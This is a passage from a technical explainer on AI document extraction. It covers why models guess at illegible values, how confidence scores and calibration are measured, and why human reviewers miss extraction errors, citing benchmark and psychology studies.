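which simplifies to p > t. In the blurred invoice above, 1,290.00 has a probability of 67%. Under ordinary scoring, returning it is the best choice. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, the expected score is about −2.3, and the model should leave the field blank.

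Extraction benchmarks differ in how they score guesses. The July *ExtractBench* (Zhang and colleagues) gives credit for a correct null on a blank field, which discourages inventing a value. But if the page has a value, a null counts as an error just as a wrong value does, so guessing at an illegible amount can't lower the score. The F1 formula given earlier is stricter if M excludes blanks, because a wrong value then lowers the score more than a missing one. On an invoice with seven printed values, six of them already correct, guessing at the seventh raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 46% chance of being right. Most accounts departments would want far better odds before paying a bill.

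Later work has extended the argument from tests to training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems rewards only responses with the right number, so declining to answer is never rewarded. It adds that the case is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), giving models a moderate reward for abstaining substantially cut their wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This is better evidence than a survey of benchmarks because it shows that changing the reward changes the behaviour.

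*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so models trained on their ratings learn to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false answers on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, says, however, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. That seems right for document extraction, where a model that can't read every smudge is good enough if it reports the ones it can't read.

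### Tests on unreadable text

A ByteDance team (He et al.) built a benchmark called KIE-HVQA to test whether models write likely values for text they cannot read clearly. Its 400 test items are identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents with some characters blurred or covered. The model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a hidden "ti". The correct output is "Beau", a gap and "ful", even though any reader of English could complete the word. This rule is essential for identity numbers, because nobody can infer the hidden digits.

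The models of the time did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0%, GPT-4o 30.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%, where 100% means that the output matches the reference exactly. These scores measure similarity by edit distance, not how often the models invented text. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on the clear characters, less than on the damaged ones, so much of the shortfall must come from something other than damage, perhaps the unusual output format. Two Qwen models of very different sizes have identical scores in every column, which suggests a copying error in the results.

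He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on damaged text, rewarding it for leaving out unreadable characters, and it reached 58.1%. Its scores on ordinary reading tasks hardly changed. Models can apparently learn to leave gaps without getting worse at reading, as we would expect from the incentive argument.

Newer models are much better at reporting that they can't read something, at least when asked. In the test with printed codes, Vohra and Xu asked each model to return the code and state whether it could read it. When the text was less than half the size that a model needed, no model got any code right, but the models rarely claimed to have read one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did so with high confidence. For the other five models, claims to have read the code and answers with high confidence together made up at most 14% of cases.

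The same models did worse on multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos, even though one option was that the image did not show enough detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged sections, which suggests that shrinking the photo had removed the detail. The Claude and Gemini models chose the "not enough detail" option in about half of these cases. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of them, and the two Claude models did so in 5 to 9%. Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the difference between Gemini's results on the two tests, since a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess.

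Extraction schemas contain both kinds of question. An account reference is like the printed code, while a currency or payment status chosen from a fixed list is like the multiple-choice question. Unlike the test with codes, most schemas have no separate field for whether the value was readable.

### The case for priors

Prior knowledge does make models more accurate. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained a model to use context when reading blurred text from real videos. The model matched much larger ones overall and beat them on text 20 pixels high or smaller. Karamolegkou and colleagues also accept that expectations can improve recognition when they complement the visual evidence rather than replace it.

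Using the prior can reduce the number of errors but push all the remaining ones toward the likely value. Suppose 1,000 invoices have the blurred digit from the first example, with 750 for 1,290.00 and 250 for 1,240.00, in line with the prior. Suppose also that the pixels alone point to the right digit 60% of the time, which gives the same odds of 1.5 to 1. A reader that used only the pixels would get 600 amounts right and 400 wrong, with errors in both directions. A reader that followed Bayes' rule would return 1,290.00 every time, because the prior outweighs the pixels even when they point to a 4. It would get 750 amounts right but misread all 250 invoices for 1,240.00.

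The second reader is more accurate, and no other method could do better on average if every field must be filled. But it gets every invoice for the less common amount wrong, always by 50.00 in the supplier's favour. Someone who knew only what invoices usually look like would have no reason to question any of the 250.

The calculation also assumes that the prior is right for these invoices, but a model's prior comes from its training documents, not from the clinic's dealings with Calder Paper. If the supplier had always charged 1,240.00, the same preference for 1,290.00 would make the model less accurate than if it used only the pixels.

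## What a model's confidence score measures

For the blurred net amount on the Calder Paper invoice, a model that follows Bayes' rule returns 1,290.00 and gives that value a probability of 67%. If the clinic saw the 67% along with the amount, it could have someone check the invoice. Many extraction systems therefore attach a confidence score to each value, which should express how likely the value is to be correct. Developers can get this score from a model in several ways, each of which measures something different.

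### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the values are right, so that 90% of the values scored 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N values into bands by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each band with the share of its values that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in band b − share correct in band b|,

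where n_b is the number of values in band b. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct values above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

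Suppose a system returns 10,000 values, of which 200 are wrong, and scores every one of them 98%. The average score equals the share correct, so the ECE is zero. But because the wrong values have the same score as the correct ones, the AUROC is 0.5, and the scores don't help the clinic find the 200 errors. Suppose another system scores the 9,800 correct values 30% and the 200 wrong ones 20%. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.69, but its AUROC is 1.0, and flagging every value scored below 25% would catch all the errors and no correct values.

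Real models can also be much better at ranking their answers by likelihood of success than at stating accurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it predicted it could resolve, and state a probability of success for each. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated probability was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning the problems it resolved tended to be those it had scored higher, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only nine successes.

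If a clerk checks the 10,000 values in order, starting with the lowest score, the AUROC determines how many correct values the clerk checks, on average, before reaching a given error. At an AUROC of 0.93, that is 7% of the 9,800 correct values, or 686. At 0.70, it is 30%, or 2,940.

Even an ideal score can leave many errors undetected. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 blurred invoices, the reader that followed Bayes' rule returned 1,290.00 every time. Its probability for that amount would be 82% on the 550 invoices where the pixels looked more like a 9, and 67% on the 450 where they looked more like a 4. Both probabilities are right, since the amount is correct on 450 of the first group and 300 of the second. But the AUROC is only 0.60. If the clinic sent the 450 lower-scored invoices to a person, it would catch 150 of the 250 errors and pay the wrong amount on the other 100. No score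 based on the same pixels and prior could separate correct answers from errors any better.

### Token log-probability

A language model writes text in fragments called tokens. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can record the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, usually as logarithms. *Native Association* (2026), which covers a system that reads players' jersey numbers, combines them into a geometric mean over the k tokens of a field:

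c = exp((1/k) × Σ log p(tᵢ | image, prompt, earlier text)).

A model's confidence score measures how probable the text was, given the page and everything else the model had received. Part of that probability comes from the prior, which is what the model would expect without seeing the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the image gain, the part of a token's log-probability that comes from the image. Suppose a model would give "EUR" a probability of 90% without seeing the invoice and 95% after seeing it. The score is 95%, although the page added only 5 percentage points.

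Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token. Suppose the model writes 1,290.00 as five tokens, "1", ",", "290", "." and "00", with probabilities of 99%, 100%, 67%, 100% and 100%. The geometric mean is 92%, even though the probability of "290" is only 67%.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining these token probabilities. The researchers trained a small open model on about 130,000 pages of Bangladeshi land registers and tested it on villages it had not seen. The lowest token probability in a field gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the field. On index pages, the first token's probability was close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.64, because a misread digit is often not the first one. For whole index pages, the mean token probability did slightly worse than the lowest (0.927 against 0.946).

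Such a score is good enough to sort work. On 53% of the index pages, every field scored at least 0.99, and 99.3% of those pages were entirely correct. In five of the fifteen villages, fewer than 99% of such pages were entirely correct.

*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested four commercial models on 1,346 deliberately degraded versions of documents. It found the first token more informative than the mean, which Munim and colleagues note is the reverse of their own result. The kind of error may explain the difference. A model choosing between Calder Paper and Tern Street Clinic as the seller decides at the first token, and the rest of the name follows almost automatically, but a misread digit can be anywhere in the number.

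The land registers were also a favourable case, because they were one kind of document and the model was trained on it. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) compared the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step of a handwriting recogniser. The comparison flagged only 236 of the 941 wrong tokens as doubtful and missed the other 705.

Forcing the output to fit a schema can distort the probabilities further. Suppose an amount is illegible, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to null, 7% to the digit 9 and 3% to the digit 4. If the schema permits only digits, the software removes null and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of 9 to 70%. *Native Association* avoids this by running the finished answer through the model again without the restriction, which adds about 10% to the time.

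### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model writes this number token by token, like the rest of its output, and the number need not match the probabilities the model calculated while writing the extracted value. For example, the model can write "98" next to an amount whose decisive token had a probability of 67%.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested recent models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each one three times. The models had to look up and combine facts, which is harder than filling in an invoice schema. They also had to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the folder contained only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5's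 scores were more useful, because 94.8% of the 97 answers it scored 90 or above were correct, compared with 65% of the 20 it scored in the eighties.

In a second test, the models read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged almost the same, 97.8, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. On the easiest questions, which took a single step, Gemini got 67.6% right.

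The grading in the document test exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. It marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as $8.4M where the reference had $8.4 million. Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right.

Newer models do not reliably give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than Google's previous generation. Companies use cheap models like Flash-Lite for bulk extraction. Jin and colleagues, who used it on bank documents, describe stated scores as often saturated and overconfident.

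Models are better at reporting that text is illegible, as Vohra and Xu found with printed codes. But legible text can still be extracted incorrectly, such as when an amount is put in the wrong field.

### Self-consistency

Another approach measures repeatability by running the model several times on the same page and counting how many runs return the same value.

Runs differ because the software picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens. Suppose a model gives 1,290.00 a probability of 67% and 1,240.00 a probability of 33%. At a temperature of 1, about two runs in three return 1,290.00. At 0.5, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, so 80% of runs return it. At zero, every run does. Agreement between runs therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the model's probabilities.

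For a simple value, self-consistency largely uses repeated runs to estimate a probability that the model has already calculated. It is still useful if the interface hides that probability, or if the model reasons at length and can reach the same value by different routes. But if the model gives a wrong value a probability of 99%, there is a 95% chance that five runs at a temperature of 1 will all return it. Such systematic errors look just like reliable readings, as they did on Kriesel's Xerox WorkCentre 7535, which made the same substitutions in every scan.

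Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using text-only questions on general knowledge and science. They asked four open models each question once in the normal way and 15 more times with some randomness, then tested how well different signals separated correct answers from two groups of errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and two sets of questions.

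| Signal | Errors that varied between runs | Same error in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between runs | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Disagreement fails in the right-hand column because Tan and colleagues chose errors on which all the runs agreed, which left no disagreement to detect. The other rows are more informative, because those signals got worse even though they were not used to define the groups.

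Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many or slightly more systematic errors, which repeated across runs. If this also holds for document extraction, systematic errors will make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, and rerunning the same model will catch a smaller proportion of its mistakes. This remains a conjecture because the models in the study are old and do not read images. The systematic errors often differed between models, which is a reason to compare the outputs of different models instead of rerunning one.

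### Probes on internal activations

To generate each token, a model's layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the answer is wrong. Developers train it by running the model on documents with known correct answers and saving the activations for right and wrong answers. A probe therefore measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during earlier mistakes.

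Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested probes on questions about text in images and videos. They counted how often each method made the right decision, keeping a correct answer or withholding a wrong one:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Self-consistency | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
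| Probes on several layers | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The middle layers usually worked better than the last ones, so some information about errors seems to fade before the model writes its answer. In another experiment that supports this, P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, asked a small open model whether each value that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted was correct. The small model's answers were right for 69.1% of fields, while always answering yes would have been right for 60.0%. Used as a score, its verdict reached an AUROC of 0.729, while a classifier trained on its activations at the same moment reached 0.929.

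Much of this advantage can disappear on unfamiliar documents. In their main system, the small model locates each extracted value on the page. Token-probability statistics from that step predicted whether the value was right with an AUROC of 0.730, and using activations raised this to 0.914. On a set of shareholder notices that the classifier had not trained on, the AUROC with activations was 0.543, barely above chance. On foreign-agent registration forms, it was 0.795.

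More labelled examples did not always help. P M and colleagues started with the version of the small model they had trained to locate values, and trained the classifier further on about 120 labelled fields from each new set. Its AUROC for the values rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registration forms.

Yao and colleagues had the same difficulty. A Qwen probe trained on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision only 53.7% of the time on their other test sets, while self-consistency, which requires fitting only a cut-off, was right 68.0% of the time. But a probe trained on their most varied set did better than self-consistency, 66.8% against 63.1%.

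*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that the task also matters. Scores were most trustworthy when models looked up facts or gave structured answers, and least trustworthy when they wrote free descriptions, which is encouraging for extraction. But when models judged their own answers, the AUROC of those judgements was lower in Chinese than in English for four of the five models. A score that works on a company's English invoices may need a separate test on its Chinese ones.

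### What commercial services return

Anyone can ask a commercial model to state its confidence or send it the same page several times, but users can't always fully control the randomness. Munim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, for example, does not accept a temperature of zero. Whether log-probabilities are available depends on the service. OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-4o, along with the five most likely tokens at each step. But according to *Native Association*, closed vision-language services do not return a confidence score for a field by default, so the customer has to build one from what the interface provides. Activations are available only for models that a company runs itself, so P M and colleagues had to probe a small open model instead of Gemini.

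OCR services often return a score for each word, as Amazon's Textract does. The score measures confidence that the word was read correctly. If the system puts Tern Street Clinic in the seller field, the OCR scores for those three words can rightly be very high even if the clinic is not the seller, because the name appears on the page exactly as returned.

Document services also sell confidence scores. LandingAI, which added them to its document-parsing service, says that a confidence signal lets customers "review exactly what needs review". That would require an AUROC of 1.0, and none of the methods above came close to that on every kind of document. The quote also describes the score's purpose rather than what it measures. A score of 95% may be an average token probability from one vendor and the output of a trained classifier from another.

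### The ExtractConf study

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compares most of these signals on the same invoices and presents ExtractConf, a system that combines 40 measurements into one score. Kumar works at the software company Perfios. The study used GPT-4o, now an old model, to extract 1,339 fields from documents in DocILE, a collection of real business invoices. Kumar trained the scoring system on 1,072 of these fields and tested it on the other 267. GPT-4o got about 27% of the fields wrong.

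ExtractConf prompts GPT-4o twice for each invoice. One prompt requests values field by field, which pushes the model to return a value for every field. The other has it scan the whole document and list the values it finds. ExtractConf collects log-probability statistics from both responses, checks whether their answers agree, and compares the answers with the text, positions and confidence scores from a separate OCR engine. It also measures image sharpness around each value. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines these measurements into a score.

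| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Self-consistency over five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier on position and sharpness | 0.814 | 0.258 |
| Classifier on agreement between the two requests | 0.828 | 0.207 |
| Classifier on log-probability and entropy statistics | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier on OCR evidence | 0.896 | 0.197 |
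| Classifier on everything | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

In the table, a classifier that used only log-probabilities and entropy (how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens) reached 0.880, close to the 0.896 for OCR. These results don't support the sharp division Kumar draws. Kumar concludes that the document, not the model, causes extraction errors, so OCR evidence measures the cause while log-probabilities measure something unrelated. The classifier's inputs include the lowest probability, the spread between tokens and the highest entropy. Taking the mean loses most of this information, as it did with the five tokens of 1,290.00. Munim and colleagues' results with the lowest probability also support this.

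The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple signals, though. The classifiers learned from more than a thousand labelled fields, and all of the classifiers were also given each field's type, such as date or free text. They could therefore learn that some types are wrong more often, whatever the model's probabilities were. Kumar also stresses that the three simple signals accept nearly every value at a cut-off of 0.5, but this is due more to the cut-off than to the signals. Munim and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.99.

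The test set contains only about 71 errors. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin is about ±0.03 for the combined score and ±0.07 for mean log-probability, or wider if errors cluster on the same invoices. The three simple signals are therefore too close to rank, and so are the log-probability and OCR classifiers. The gap between 0.744 and 0.880 is too large to be sampling error.

One of the paper's main results is arithmetically impossible. The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the 80% of fields with the highest scores. But about 27 of every 100 fields are wrong, so even if all 20 rejected fields are wrong, at least 7 errors remain among the 80 accepted, which limits accuracy to about 92%. The abstract gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is smaller.

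Kumar also applied the classifier to 828 fields from CORD, a set of receipts, without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.858, a respectable result on a different kind of document, but the ECE was 0.237. Recalibrating the classifier with labelled receipts cut the ECE to 0.025. A company would have to label some of its own documents to get the same benefit.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

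Recalibration replaces each score s with a corrected one, g(s). The developer fits g on documents whose correct values are known, so that the new scores match how often the extracted values are right. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases.

In both methods g never decreases, so a value that scored lower than another before the correction cannot score higher afterwards. AUROC depends only on that order, so the correction cannot improve it except by creating ties. A staircase creates ties because different scores on the same step become equal. This would account for the small change in ExtractConf's AUROC, from 0.928 to 0.926, while its ECE fell by 83%. P M and colleagues tried temperature scaling with 100 labelled fields from each new kind of document. The ECE improved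 in all eight settings, by 0.004 to 0.159, and the AUROC and the other ranking figures they checked stayed the same in 399 of 400 cases. They point out that a developer could have accepted exactly the same values by using the 100 fields to choose a better cut-off instead.

If a model assigns every answer a confidence score of 98% and is right 83% of the time, recalibration can lower the score to 83% but cannot identify which answers are wrong. Ranking some answers as more reliable than others requires new information, such as separate corrections for dates and amounts, or evidence from outside the model.

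The corrected scores are also accurate only for the mix of documents used to correct them. Suppose the 10,000 values from the beginning of this section include 9,500 from clean scans, of which 1% are wrong, and 500 from phone photos, of which 21% are wrong. That makes 200 errors, so a score of 98% for every value is perfectly calibrated. If photos make up 2,000 of the next 10,000 values and the error rates stay the same, there will be 500 errors, but the system will still report 98%.

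## Why people checking extracted values miss errors

The usual safeguard against extraction errors is a person who reviews the output before anyone uses it. A clerk can judge the extracted values without opening the invoice, or compare each value with the page. A clerk can also type in the values from the page without seeing the system's output, and software then compares the two sets.

Reviewers who look only at the extracted values catch only the errors that look odd. In the earlier calculation, where most errors were plausible, this kind of review lowered the error rate from 2% to 1.9%. Comparing the values with the page could in principle catch every error on the Calder Paper invoice, because the page shows 1,240.00 where the screen shows 1,290.00, but in practice people overlook many such differences. Many review screens also display the page next to the fields without requiring the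 clerk to look at it, so clerks who are supposed to compare the two may only glance at the values.

### Comparing and retyping

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data from paper sheets into a computer. One group typed everything once (single entry), another typed it once and then checked the screen against the paper (visual checking), and the third typed it twice and resolved the mismatches (double entry). After training, each student entered 30 sheets with six types of data. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry. These errors gave two-thirds of the visual-checking group a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, and some values were off by more than 0.40.

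A ratio of 31 partly reflects how few errors double entry left, since dividing by a very small number gives a large result. Later experiments by Barchard's group found a much smaller gap. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, in *Double Entry*, gave 101 students a file that someone else had already typed, with errors planted in it. This is closer to checking an AI system's output. Each student checked 20 sheets of 26 values by one of four methods:

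| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time that double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 1 | – |
| Reading the paper aloud to oneself | 2 times | 34% |
| Visual checking | 2.4 times | 45% |
| Listening to a partner read the paper aloud | 4.7 times | 60% |

Other estimates that Maxim and colleagues cite vary just as much. In one experiment, visual checking and reading aloud left only 20% more errors than double entry. In another, double entry detected 69% of errors and reading aloud with a partner detected 40%. Double entry consistently performs better, but the factor of 31 is not a reliable basis for planning a review department.

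In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues repeated the planted-error test with 412 students. Whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made their two sets of entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes by changing a correct value to a wrong one. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

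### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

A clerk has to read a value to type it, but can approve an extracted value without reading every digit. Clerks are more tempted to do this when nearly every value is right. The result is what psychologists call the prevalence effect, in which searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures had one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, and repeated the experiment with 20 young adults looking for tools among blurred, rotated objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

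| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed without the key | Tools missed with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could press a key to correct their answer, the rise in misses was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly, out of habit. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average. This explanation does not cover every case, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which a chance to correct the answer did not remove the effect from harder searches.

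Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six in the laboratory. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but that would more likely make them less careful there than in the clinic.

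The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for extraction because each kind of error is rarer than errors as a whole. If 2% of all fields are wrong, the extracted seller may be wrong on only one invoice in a thousand.

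### How far this applies to documents

None of these experiments used documents, and comparing two amounts differs from looking for a tumour. Most of this research uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, meaning how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Lower prevalence consistently makes the criterion stricter, but its effect on sensitivity varies between studies.

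A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Let e be the share of values that are wrong, and L the number of times likelier the clerk's evidence is if the value is wrong than if it is right. A clerk who wants to minimise total cost should report an error only if

L > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error).

Let L be how many times more likely the evidence is if the value is wrong than if it is right. If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, a clerk should object only when L exceeds 1 if half the values are wrong, 49 if 2% are wrong, and 499 if 0.2% are. When a blurred digit looks slightly more like a 4 than a 9, the error rate can therefore determine whether the clerk objects to an extracted value of 1,290.00. Because the clerk expects the system to be usually right, it takes stronger evidence to prompt an objection.

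On a clean invoice, however, anyone who looks at both numbers can easily see that 1,240.00 and 1,290.00 differ, so a stricter criterion would make no practical difference. The danger is that the clerk stops looking closely, as in Fleck and Mitroff's fast searches. But in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, participants, even novices, did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The prevalence effect is therefore likely to be worst when clerks work fast or from poor scans, and may be small when they carefully compare clear print.

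If it does carry over, it explains why a better model's remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose a clerk checks 10,000 values and misses errors at the rates in the middle column of the table above. The clerk misses 190 of 1,000 errors when 10% of the values are wrong, and 62 of 200 when 2% are wrong. The better model still leaves fewer errors in the accounts, but missed errors fall only about threefold while total errors fall fivefold. At the miss rates in the right-hand column, both would fall fivefold.

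Confidence scores can help, because sending a clerk only the doubtful values makes errors more common among the values the clerk sees. Suppose 10,000 values contain 200 errors, and 100 of those errors are among the 500 lowest-scored values. The clerk then sees one error in every five values instead of one in fifty, but nobody reviews the other 100 errors.

### Automation bias

Reviewers of AI output also know that a machine proposed the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. People may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow the system when it is wrong. In invoice review, a clerk might skip the account reference because it has a high confidence score, or approve an incorrect amount of 1,290.00 even though the correct one is visible.

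Showing the value first can also change what the clerk sees on the page. If the tens digit is blurred, a clerk who has just read 1,290.00 on the screen may well see a 9. If the model misread that digit, the clerk would then make the same mistake for related reasons.

The evidence on the strength of automation bias is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that found automation bias in experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. An accounts clerk is more like these experts than like an online worker, but may pay less attention after checking invoices all afternoon.

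People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the United States Military Academy and the general public identified objects with AI advice. When the advice contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But these participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, while in most document review people see the AI's answer first.

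### Planted errors in values from an "AI"

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice review. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. (Scopes are the standard categories of emissions.) Although the statements credited an AI, the researchers wrote the values by hand, copying the kinds of error that a language model had made on the same material.

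Workers caught 82% of the errors in which digits had been changed or confused, and about 77% of those in which the value was in the table but belonged to a different year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to use the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. These three kinds of error resemble, in order, misreadings, values in the wrong field, and mistakes in fields with a tricky definition, such as net and gross. Workers missed nearly one in five of even the easiest errors, although the table was on the same screen and they spent close to a minute on each one.

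A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did not correlate with the total time a worker took, though slower workers missed fewer errors once the analysis controlled for other traits. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. These workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). An accounts department should still worry about the missed errors, because paying a wrong amount usually costs more than rechecking a correct one.

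The experiment is a limited guide to production. It used only ten tables, so each detection rate rests on very few examples. Every worker was told the values came from an AI, so the results can't separate the effect of trust in the machine from that of the task's difficulty. Four of the values in the seven scored tables were wrong, a far higher error rate than a clerk would see with a good extraction system. Whether the first three tables were all right or all wrong had no effect on how people treated the rest. This doesn't support the idea that a good run makes reviewers careless, but three tables are a short run compared with a week of correct invoices.

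*For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore be well worth having, but the paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A blank due date field in the data extracted from an invoice is a reason to search the page, but a clerk who has seen many invoices without a due date may not bother.

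### When AI help makes reviewers more accurate

AI can also improve a review by finding the evidence for the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond, so court staff have to find any defects in the claim themselves. They check over a dozen requirements in about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited.

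The researchers' assistant first uses GPT-4.1 to pick out relevant quotes and tables from the case file. Software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students in two groups, one with the assistant and one without, reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the assistant were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%).

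| Share of correct decisions | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
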